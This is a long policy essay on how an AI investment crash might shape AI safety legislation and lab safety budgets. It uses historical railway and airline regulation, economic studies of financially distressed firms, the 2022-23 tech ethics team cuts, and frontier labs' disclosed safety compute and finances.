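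Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, developed this argument in *Bubble Politics* after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when policymakers were asking whether the model was a flop. Frontier AI experts earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than expected. If policymakers decide that a bubble has burst, he argues, they will reread their meeting notes and hold the boldest predictions against the people who made them.

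Leicht expects a crash to hurt policies that promote AI as well as safety policy. Governments have justified faster permits and subsidies by promising economic and military dominance, and falling share prices would help the groups that lost those disputes, including unions, copyright owners and environmentalists. Safety policy would suffer because the case for it depends most on rapid progress and neither party naturally supports it. The American right dislikes regulation, and the left distrusts predictions from Silicon Valley. Populist politicians could say the experts had been wrong and press for cruder rules.

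Leicht advises people working on AI policy to deliberately keep quiet for a while and come back when the conversation picks up. Anyone who spends the bust explaining that they had predicted only one kind of progress will draw attention to their own earlier claims.

Leicht also thinks a small bust could lead to better rules if it separated the debate about frontier AI from the commercial success of chatbots, provided that serious people kept their credibility. Politicians judge AI by the products they can see, but some of the worst risks come from models that labs use internally and never sell.

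Ellen and Leicht both expect that after a crash, AI companies would lose protection, general anger at AI would grow, and arguments about superintelligence would persuade fewer people. They differ over whether the resulting laws would be any good. A limit on computing power that passes because voters dislike their electricity bills would still slow the training of dangerous models. But a law written to address electricity bills might exempt a lab's research, or limit new buildings while leaving existing ones alone, because nobody drafting it would be thinking about catastrophe.

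The loss of credibility after GPT-5's disappointing reception did not stop California from enacting SB 53, a law explicitly about catastrophic risk, seven weeks later. This is only a small test of Leicht's fear, since a mild disappointment isn't a crash and California's legislature is friendlier to regulation than Congress.

### Rescues, mergers and a government with a stake

A crash might also tie the industry and the government more closely together. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the suggestion after a public outcry. J.P. Morgan's analysts added up the private money available for the build-out and found a $1.4 trillion shortfall, which they labeled as a need for "Alternative Capital/Government".

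Scherer distinguishes between open bailouts, such as loan guarantees or buying shares, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or legal obligations. Open bailouts would be very unpopular. Ramzanali is more worried about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. Covert bailouts are the bigger danger for safety, because waiving a testing rule costs the treasury nothing. American railroads won this kind of relief in 1897, when they got more time to meet a coupler requirement.

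The politics would be hardest if something other than AI caused the recession, which Scherer calls the "lucky recession". If a war or a trade dispute brought AI companies down, they could present themselves as innocent victims, as the airlines did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress rescued the airlines, but most of the large ones still went bankrupt or sold themselves to rivals over the next several years. Scherer and Ramzanali both reply that AI companies are not like banks, because nobody keeps their savings at OpenAI and bankruptcy courts can reorganize a software company without freezing customers' deposits.

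If the government does not intervene, stronger companies may buy weaker ones. Several of Ellen's readers expected Microsoft or another backer to absorb a failing lab. Scherer wants regulators to block sales of OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds to the technology giants, arguing that the giants already have too much power.

For safety alone, a merger has some advantages. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt an independent lab, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent. California's revenue test also counts affiliated companies, so a small lab bought by a much larger company would not escape SB 53's main duties. But three or four very rich companies would be harder to regulate than a dozen worried ones. Scherer also notes that about 30 percent of staff typically become redundant after a merger within an industry, and that support staff who bring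 in no revenue tend to lose their jobs first.

A government that lends to labs, owns part of them or depends on them for its own work would have its own reasons to avoid delaying new models. Each month a regulator held one back would cost the treasury money. But a company asking for help is in a weak bargaining position. British officials had more leverage over badly equipped railways when the companies asked Parliament for new powers. Ramzanali thinks any relief should bring public benefits, such as a public stake in the company. A government could also require outside testing in return for help, but not if it has ruled out every kind of help.

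### Do governments already hold back?

Fear of hurting investment already seems to affect AI policy. Three weeks after Friar's remark, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he added. "We can't afford to go backwards." Trump had already signed an order in 2025 encouraging federal agencies to support data centers with loans, tax incentives and access to federal land. About forty states subsidize data centers. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs pays no state or local sales tax.

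Recent stock market falls have given governments a reason to worry about restricting AI. The Nasdaq fell 147 points, well under 1 percent, on a Monday in September after AI executives, including Amodei, called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The fall on November 5 was much larger. Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, attributes it to investors' fear that a Democratic Congress and the states would restrict AI and data centers. If funding conditions remain worse, expected regulation will have caused part of the decline, and the industry will be able to say so. Scherer predicted that AI companies would blame regulators and public opposition for any crash. W. M. Grosvenor blamed the Grangers for the Panic of 1873 on much weaker evidence.

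Fear of losing investment is hard to separate from other motives. An administration may hold back from regulating because it wants to beat China, because donors ask it to, or because it thinks regulation is a mistake. The European Commission gave late standards as a reason for its proposed delay, but it also wanted to cut costs for business. The fear doesn't always deter politicians, either. By early 2026, some in Georgia, Virginia and Illinois were proposing to cut back their states' subsidies.

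A crash could weaken or strengthen companies' threat to stop investing if they are regulated. Companies with no money to invest have less to withhold, but railroads used this threat successfully during the depression of the 1870s, mostly against places that still had no line. Similarly, a state with many finished data centers might be ready to regulate after a crash, while one still hoping for its first would be more cautious. Federal lawmakers would hear from both kinds of state.

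### What lawmakers did after the November falls

Much of the activity in Washington has been about bailouts, and some of it began before the market fell. On October 29, thirteen House Democrats introduced a resolution against an AI bailout (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026). The resolution (Casar, 2026) would have the House refuse new money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that face collapse because of AI, and support workers and others who are harmed. It covers covert bailouts as well as open ones, so in principle it would rule out special exemptions from safety rules for a company in trouble.

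The resolution would only express an opinion, and it expires with this Congress in January. Its supporters will have more power in the next Congress. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that Maxine Waters, who led the resolution with Greg Casar, is expected to chair the House committee that oversees banks and markets.

On November 6, the day after the first big fall, MIT Technology Review reported that Democrats were preparing to call technology executives before Congress. Sanders wanted a national moratorium on data centers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari planned to pause the development of advanced AI, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Only Ansari's plan is aimed directly at dangerous AI. Both proposals seem to have been prompted more by the election than by share prices, since a legislator who expected to be in the majority had reason to announce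 plans that week whatever the market did.

The later and larger fall, in the week of November 20, produced more statements about money. Watchdog groups asked lawmakers to rule out taxpayer rescues (Common Dreams, *'Not One Dollar'*, 2026). In the Wall Street Journal, Senator Adam Schiff promised there would be none, and he repeated the promise in a newsletter on November 23. His *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) argues for financial regulation, criticizing opaque debt and the special companies set up to hold it, but also says AI has "boundless potential".

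So far, the response resembles the one in the years after Britain's Railway Mania or at the start of the debate that led to Sarbanes-Oxley, when lawmakers talked about lost money and hidden debts. But three weeks of speeches at the end of an outgoing Congress are weak evidence of what the next one will do.

### What the public would blame

A crash could lead to different laws depending on what people blame for it. If they blame dishonest accounts, the likely result is disclosure regulation, as in 1868 and 2002. Ramzanali saw no evidence of criminal fraud in AI as of March 2026, but pointed to companies that kept changing how many years they expected their chips to last, which changes their reported profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission's interest in Nvidia's accounts makes a scandal more plausible now. A scandal with a single culprit might not lead to new laws, though, since removing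 George Hudson seemed to satisfy Parliament in 1849.

If people blame data centers, the laws will concern electricity prices, water and land. Voters have already begun raising these issues without a crash. If people blame job losses, Congress would probably turn to unemployment insurance and public works. A deep recession could also make safety rules look like a threat to the remaining jobs, an argument opponents constantly made against the climate bill in 2009 and 2010.

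Passing safety law would require blame for physical harm rather than for lost money. Parliament acted on train brakes after the Armagh rail disaster, and Congress finished a rail safety law during the panic of 2008 after the Chatsworth train collision. A serious accident caused by an AI system could have the same effect, with or without a market crash. A market crash would matter most if it helped cause the accident, for example if a bankrupt company left a model running with nobody watching it. Voters could then blame bad finances for physical harm. In 1847 Edward Strutt suspected that bad finances were making railways dangerous, but he had no single disaster to prove it.

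Such an accident still wouldn't guarantee a law, since the mine safety bill failed even after the Upper Big Branch explosion.

### Whether a draft is ready

Reformers are well prepared on finance. The AI Bubble Transparency Act, a 2026 bill, would give policymakers details of private lending to AI companies (Americans for Financial Reform, *AFR Endorses the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026). Any member of Congress can reintroduce it in January. Most of Ramzanali's proposals are less developed, but several extend ideas that Congress has used before, including the 1933 separation of ordinary banks from investment banks.

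Whether a crash would make a safety law easier or harder to pass depends on the rule. California already requires labs to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Europe has similar rules. Congress could copy California's law, SB 53, in a few weeks, much as Parliament in 1889 could copy the Board of Trade's conditions for railway brakes. The labs already comply with SB 53, so it would be harder for them to argue that a national version is impossible.

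Amodei's stronger proposals are less ready to become law. To block a risky training run, an official would need a test that shows when a run is too dangerous, and the labs, governments and outside researchers do not yet agree on one. The government would also need people who could apply it. Britain's railway inspectors could already recognise a bad bridge when Parliament let them postpone the opening of a railway in 1842. But the 1889 bill lost its clause on couplings partly because nobody had settled on a design, and the stronger AI proposals could fail for a similar reason.

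That makes the period before a crash more important than the crash itself. If evaluators agree on a usable standard in 2027, it might quickly become law after a later accident or shift in power. Without one, even a very favorable Congress would probably pass something like SB 53 and leave the harder question to an agency. Leicht's advice to keep quiet after a crash fits with this as long as people keep writing standards in the meantime.

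### Whether AI keeps improving after the money stops

Todd's one consolation was that a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, and therefore more time to prepare. If so, a few years without new safety laws might do little harm. The danger would be that the public stopped worrying while models kept getting better.

Leicht thinks that combination is likely because many leading researchers work on AI out of conviction and would stay for less money, and because most of the computing power for the next few years was already under contract when Leicht wrote in 2025. Those contracts are less secure than they looked, since Microsoft has already canceled one with Oracle. Croucher also argues that the technology can thrive while many of its financiers fail. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

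One of Ellen's readers argued that a crash could help the labs. A company can cut its spending on training and research within weeks, but a data center needs years of customers to pay for itself, so a bust would hurt the cloud companies most and leave a glut of cheap computing power. Ellen agreed, but worried that researchers who no longer had to ship chatbots might use the chips, which would keep working for at least three years, to find more efficient kinds of AI. Another reader expected the opposite, that investors would leave because progress had slowed and the labs would then cut the research that might have revived it.

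Which of these happens probably depends on why the money stops. If lenders leave because interest rates are high or because chips wear out before they earn back their cost, AI research continues on existing computing power. If they leave because new models have stopped improving, progress has already slowed before the money stops. The falls of November 2026 look like the first case. In the same week that investors sold, Anthropic's researchers reported that its models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, though they also said it would take time before AI could improve itself without people.

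Britain's railways also kept growing after their share prices crashed, so inspectors had more work. Safety law eventually recovered because trains kept having accidents that anyone could see. Models that labs use only internally could become more dangerous for years without any comparable public sign, unless incident reports like those California requires reach people who can act on them.

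## How companies short of money treat safety

Where the law sets no requirement, a company decides for itself how much to spend on safety. A crash can change that decision because it leaves the company with less cash and its owners with less to lose if something goes wrong. Economists have looked for both effects, mostly in airlines, factories and mines. Most found that poorer companies are less safe, but the effects are usually modest and there are exceptions.

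### Too poor to sue

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care a judgment-proof company will take, and a small example shows the reasoning.

Suppose an accident would cost 500 and has a 2 percent chance of happening, and spending 3 on safety halves that chance. The expected cost of the accident falls from 10 to 5, so a company that could pay the full 500 spends 3 to save 5. A company with assets of 100 can't lose more than 100, so its expected loss falls only from 2 to 1, and it doesn't spend the 3. The precaution would still reduce the expected cost of the accident by 5, but 4 of that benefit would now go to the possible victims.

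In this example, a company takes the precaution only if its assets are above 300, since 1 percent of 300 is 3. A company that shrinks from 600 to 250 in a crash would drop the precaution even though its product is just as dangerous. Debt makes this worse. If a neocloud has pledged chips worth 400 against loans of 350, accident victims could probably collect only about 50.

The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so taking the precaution removes all of its liability instead of half. A company with assets of 200 would spend 3 to save 4, compared with saving only 2 under strict liability. The level of assets above which the precaution is worthwhile falls to 150, which gives mid-sized companies, but not the poorest, a reason to take the precaution.

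Shavell also showed that poor companies take on risks they should avoid. Suppose an activity is worth 6 to a company. Even with the precaution, the activity costs 8 (3 for safety and 5 in expected harm), so a company that would have to pay for all the harm stays out. A company with assets of 100 skips the precaution, expects to pay 2, and goes ahead.

Real companies may not behave as the model predicts. Moses and Savage (1990) point out in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that another airline usually buys a failing one, and that an accident would lower the price. Golbe and Filer note in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* that only about a tenth of companies in financial distress end in liquidation, and that shareholders often keep a stake after a bankruptcy. Owners who expect to sell their company or keep a stake in it still have a reason to be careful about safety,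 and managers who fear bankruptcy may be extra careful.

A company can also cut safety because it is short of cash, even if its owners have a lot to lose. Its managers may know that spending on safety now will save more later, but need the money for this month's interest payment. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) explains that safety is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the benefit well. Most companies don't track what they spend on it.

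### Railroads and airlines

In a 1983 paper, Devra Golbe found that American railroads in financial difficulty in the 1960s had weaker safety records. Golbe measured financial health by net income and rate of return. Financial trouble may have made the railroads less safe, but accidents may also have caused the financial trouble, because derailments cost money.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, dealt with this problem better, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left before interest and taxes, with its accidents in the following year. The comparison adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska, and changes over time that affected every airline.

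A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that the whole result comes from some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

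According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a rise of 5 percentage points in an airline's profit margin went with about 5 percent fewer accidents and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones. If the 1990 estimate behind these figures held for a much bigger change, an airline whose margin fell by 20 points would have about 20 percent more accidents. General progress in safety mattered more, though. The accident rate per flight was 54 percent lower in the decade after Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 than in the decade before.

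The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. This may be because large airlines have more money to draw on, or because inspectors watch them more closely. If AI companies are similar, a crash in AI investment would threaten safety more at an indebted startup than at Alphabet.

Moses and Savage, who had seen earlier versions of Rose's work, called the evidence very slim. Golbe's 1986 study of 11 airlines in the 1960s had also found no significant link. Rose replied that accidents are rare, averaging 1.3 per airline per year in the larger sample, so a small study could easily miss an effect of this size.

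A later study contradicts Rose's findings on companies in serious trouble. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by putting off maintenance, while one far below can't. If so, the risk may be greatest early in an investment crash, when managers still hope to meet their targets.

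### Factories and mines

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the listed companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher. That is a larger difference than earlier researchers had found for a safety inspection that ended in a fine or for a union at the plant.

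Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax break in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
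| Financial crisis of 2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Swings in the oil price | Non-oil plants owned by companies that also produced oil | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

These effects are modest for such large changes in cash flow, since one standard deviation is about 15 percent of a company's assets. The crisis test is the most relevant to an AI crash but also the weakest, because the companies with debt coming due were in different industries from the rest and their injury rates had already been moving differently before 2008. The oil test relies on only 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that each test has other possible explanations but argue that no single alternative explains all three results, which is reasonable evidence of causation but not proof.

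Golbe and Filer, by contrast, found that companies with more debt generally had fewer serious violations in 5,492 safety inspections at 793 American plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies also had fewer, as expected. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a company short of money may cut things that inspectors don't check, such as training or the time workers get to fix a machine. Golbe and Filer had also warned that companies with a lot of debt might favor equipment that lenders and inspectors can see. A struggling company could therefore pass its inspections while becoming more dangerous.

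Loans usually come with conditions, called covenants, such as a limit on total debt. If a company breaks one, the lender gains influence over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after a company breaks a covenant, and attributes this to the cost cuts that lenders demand.

A shortage of money can also make work safer by slowing it down. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, whose owners can't control world prices. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because each hour spent on safety meant losing more valuable production. But when a mine's owner received extra cash without a reason to produce more, injuries fell. American railroad deaths also rose in the boom after 1900. An AI crash might therefore relieve the pressure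 to release models quickly while cutting the money to test them, and the mining results suggest that the first effect can be larger. That depends on labs slowing down when money is short, and a lab that needs a new product to attract investors might speed up instead.

### Research budgets and credit

Much AI safety work is research, and in theory a slump is a good time for research, since engineers who are not busy filling orders can work on something new. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors tested this in a 2012 paper using data on about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004. They counted a company as having credit problems if it had failed to pay its suppliers.

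As the theory predicts, companies with good access to credit put a larger share of their investment into research in recessions. At companies that struggled to borrow, the share fell in recessions and then rose by less than it had fallen in the next upturn. This pattern appeared in industries that rely heavily on outside money or own few physical assets.

Research is hard to borrow against. A bank can repossess a building, but most research spending goes to salaries, and what it produces is mostly knowledge held by employees who can leave. The payoff is also distant and hard for outsiders to judge. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen found in 2009 that young American high-tech companies paid for research mainly from their own cash flow and from selling shares. Changes in those two sources explained most of the American research boom of the 1990s. Older companies' research was much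 less sensitive to either.

None of these studies separates safety research from the rest. In a slump, a lab could protect safety research because it costs little compared with training models, or cut it first because it brings in little revenue. The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 show how several companies treated similar work.

### The team cuts of 2022 and 2023

Technology shares fell hard in 2022 as interest rates rose, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began laying people off. Several of these companies shrank or closed the teams that looked for social harm in their products.

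| Team | What happened to it | Cuts across the company |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, responsible innovation | Closed in September 2022; about two dozen people, most of whom Meta expected to move to other teams | 13% in November 2022 |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | All but one of fewer than 20 people laid off in November 2022 | About 50% |
| Twitter, trust and safety | About 15% laid off in November 2022 | About 50% |
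| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 people in 2020, 7 after a reorganization in October 2022, none after March 2023 | Under 5%, announced in January 2023 |

All three ethics teams lost a far larger share of their staff than their companies did. Twitter's trust and safety department, which enforced rules on abusive posts, lost a much smaller share. Advertisers and governments noticed quickly when that department's work failed, but few people outside the company would have noticed if it had stopped studying bias in its algorithms.

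Lack of money explains only some of these cuts. Twitter is the clearest example, because Elon Musk's purchase in October 2022 had left it with about $13 billion of debt. Meta's revenue had just fallen for the first time, but it still made a large profit. Microsoft earned more than $70 billion in its 2022 financial year and was investing billions in OpenAI when it closed its team. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft's leaders were pressing staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, so this cut looks more like a product of the AI boom than of a shortage of money.

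A team's closure is also an imperfect measure of spending. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set its rules, and later reported that its staff working on responsible AI had grown from about 350 to more than 400 during 2023. Reporters seldom write about teams that survive, so it is unclear how typical these three were.

The teams' fortunes since then have not followed the market closely. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Google split up its responsible innovation group in early 2024. Both companies were then spending more on AI than ever. Twitter, now called X, continued to cut trust and safety. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the company had lost 30 percent of its trust and safety staff and 80 percent of its safety engineers since the purchase. Some frontier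 labs have also lost safety teams during the boom.

### What protects safety spending

Legal duties protect safety best when someone enforces them before an accident. A company with no money left can ignore the threat of a large fine or a lawsuit because it could not pay either. Shavell most favors direct regulation when a company must take the required steps before it may operate, as an airline must before it can fly. The threat of prison also works on managers whose companies are broke, though it is costly for the public.

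Evidence on whether regulation makes up for weak finances is encouraging but thin. A 1989 study of American nuclear plants, which are among the most closely inspected workplaces in the country, found no link between a company's credit rating and its safety. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* reports that safety rules were most closely associated with better railroad safety in the years when economic regulation had weakened railroads' own incentives to be safe. Safety also improved as Congress loosened economic regulation.

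Safety rules need inspectors to enforce them, and a government may be short of money at the same time as the industry. Moses and Savage report that federal inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, while many new airlines started flying. The aviation agency admitted that it had not done most routine inspections. Accident rates kept falling, but investigators partly blamed poor oversight of pilot certification for an Air Florida crash in Washington in 1982. Regulators can also agree to delay a rule, as they did when American railroads asked for more time to fit couplers.

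Insurance could restore a poor company's incentive to take precautions, but such a company has little reason to buy it. In the earlier example, four-fifths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the company with assets of 100 would otherwise leave to its victims. If the law required that company to buy cover for the full 500, an insurer that could see whether the company had taken the precaution would charge about 10 without it and 5 with it. The company would then spend 3 on the precaution to save about 5 on the premium, as a rich company would.

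If the insurer can't tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium is the same either way and the company has no reason to spend anything on it. Compulsory cover could then make things worse, since an uninsured company with assets of 400 would have taken the precaution to protect them. Shavell makes the same point about what insurers can observe in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). An insurer can easily check that a lab has run a safety test, but it would struggle to judge whether the test would catch a dangerous model. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which suggests they don't yet know how to price the risk.

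Shavell considers two other remedies. A government could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though that would also shut out small companies that could afford the expected harm of 5 but not the full 500. Or courts could make a richer company share the liability of a poorer one it controls. For AI, that might mean a cloud company with a large stake in a lab, but only if the stake gave it a real say in how the lab worked.

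Customers punish visible failures, but usually not for long. Moses and Savage cite research estimating that the average jet airline lost demand worth about 15 percent of one month's revenue after an accident. Twitter's advertisers reacted more strongly. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was losing cash because of this drop and its debt. Yet the trust and safety staff kept shrinking. The loss of advertising didn't bring the safety spending back, and may have left less money for it.

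Unions have protected safety more steadily, partly because it is their members who get hurt. Golbe and Filer note that inspectors check unionized American plants more often and more thoroughly. But other researchers have found that companies use debt to strengthen their bargaining position against unions, so a union may have less influence just when its members need it. The ethics teams at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had no union contract to protect them, and the people most at risk from a company's AI models are mostly outside the company and have no part in its labor negotiations.

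## What AI labs spend on safety and what a crash would cut

No law or union contract fixes how much a frontier lab spends on making its models safe, so the amount depends on what the lab's leaders want and what they can afford. Outsiders can see little of either. The most precise recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026.

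### What the 6 percent measures

Anthropic released the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, five days after Amodei called for slower AI development. The company reported the share of its AI research that AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic included computing power partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

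Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power that went to its AI research and development during one week in July. Research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two shares could overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research.

Measuring safety spending as a fraction of research computing leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work, and the chips that serve customers. A figure from a single week can also mislead, because a lab in the middle of a big training run would report a lower share than it would a month later, even if its safety researchers were doing the same work.

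The choice of denominator matters a lot. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system for labs to disclose how they use their chips, and illustrate it with an invented lab:

| Use of computing power | Share of the lab's total |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, including 2% that feeds back into training | 21% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
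| Systems that watch for misuse by customers | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |

Suppose that all the research with little effect on capabilities is safety research. It uses 4 percent of the lab's total computing power, or about 6 percent (4/68) of its research computing power. If the lab also counts the systems that monitor for misuse, safety uses 8 percent of the total. The lab could truthfully report 4, 6 or 8 percent.

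The numerator, safety spending, is harder to pin down because much research, such as work on getting models to follow instructions better, makes a model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capabilities research, to stop labs from relabeling it as safety research. A lab with a looser rule would report a higher safety share for the same work.

Checking the numbers would take a lot of work. Under Dean and Larsen's system, a lab would log every job run on its chips, including who started it and what code and data it used. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would verify the result. About every two weeks, the lab would publish its shares and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as not advancing capabilities. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks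 could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a lab's computing power, the error could be as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

### What is known about the other labs

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, of which about $19 billion went to research and development of every kind, according to 周 (2026), in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. If safety had taken the same share of that research money as it took of Anthropic's research computing, it would have cost about $1.1 billion, or 3 percent of OpenAI's total spending. This is only a rough estimate, because the share comes from another company and covers only computing. Still, it suggests that closing its safety teams would not save a lab that was losing tens of billions of dollars a year.

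Public information about safety work at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is mostly about staffing. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. But the whole lab was also growing, so this doesn't show whether safety's share of staff rose. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only two or three people on its safety team for much of 2025. Head counts don't show what share of computing power goes to safety, and they depend on who counts as a safety researcher.

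No rule requires AI labs to disclose what they spend on safety. California's SB 53 makes large labs publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but not budgets. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs report the share of their computing power that goes to safety, first in those plans and later in their financial reports, where a false number could lead to serious penalties.

### Who has money, and who has promised it away

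Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, on October 26. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had also agreed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

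Anthropic then raised $91.6 billion in the November share sale and another $26 billion in a private sale alongside it, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Much of that article is about OpenAI and relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, The Information and the Financial Times.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money on hand | About $249 billion, counting November's sales | More than $130 billion at the end of September |
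| Promised to computing suppliers | Roughly $800 billion | About $750 billion through 2030 |
| Money on hand as a share of those promises | 31% | 17% |
| Cash flow | $3.9 billion in, first half of 2026 | About $45 billion out, forecast for 2026 |

The Anthropic total excludes fees and anything the company has earned or spent since the date of the prospectus figures. The two companies' spending commitments probably also cover different years. Both companies expect to pay for most of them from future revenue, so the table mainly shows how much each could lose before running into trouble.

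OpenAI could absorb a much smaller loss. Its $130 billion on hand would last almost three years at this year's burn rate, but that rate will rise as its promised payments come due. If OpenAI paid the $750 billion it has promised evenly over 2027 to 2030, it would owe nearly $190 billion a year. It expects revenue of $35 billion this year and has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027. The plans in a July presentation were even larger, with $856 billion for computing and $278 billion of cash burned, more than twice what the company has on hand (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

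OpenAI needs investors to keep funding it. In October it cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during the fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By early December the round still hadn't closed.

OpenAI has little conventional debt to default on. In June it had none, and it spent only $46 million a quarter on its own buildings and equipment, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. It owes rent to the companies that own the data centers, so in a crash it would have to bargain with suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia, some of which are in difficulty themselves or have invested in OpenAI.

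xAI is now a division of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Rockets and satellites bring in money of their own, so xAI is less exposed than an independent startup, but part of its parent's income now comes from a rival lab. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, a site for investors. If Anthropic ran short of money, SpaceX could lose $15 billion a year with three months' warning. SpaceX could also cut off a competitor. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies, estimates that a sudden move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

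A crash would threaten Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs the least. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising and cloud computing, and Meta's advertising business is also very profitable. Both could pay for safety research through a long crash. But companies that can afford safety and related work may still cut it, as Microsoft did when it closed its ethics and society team.

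### Who could stop Anthropic from cutting?

Anthropic has an unusual structure meant to protect its mission from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove most of the board. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

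An investor who wanted to save money by shrinking the safety teams could not outvote the founders. In a crash, this would protect the teams from investors, who would normally press a newly public company to cut anything that didn't earn money. But the founders could still cut safety spending themselves, because their voting control sets no minimum. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware company for failing to balance its duties, so the people whom a dangerous model might harm could not bring such a suit.

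Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks well suited to running a company, but not as if it was chosen to oversee AI safety. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Some of this probably reflects how companies write for investors, and a prospectus is poor evidence of what founders would do under financial stress.

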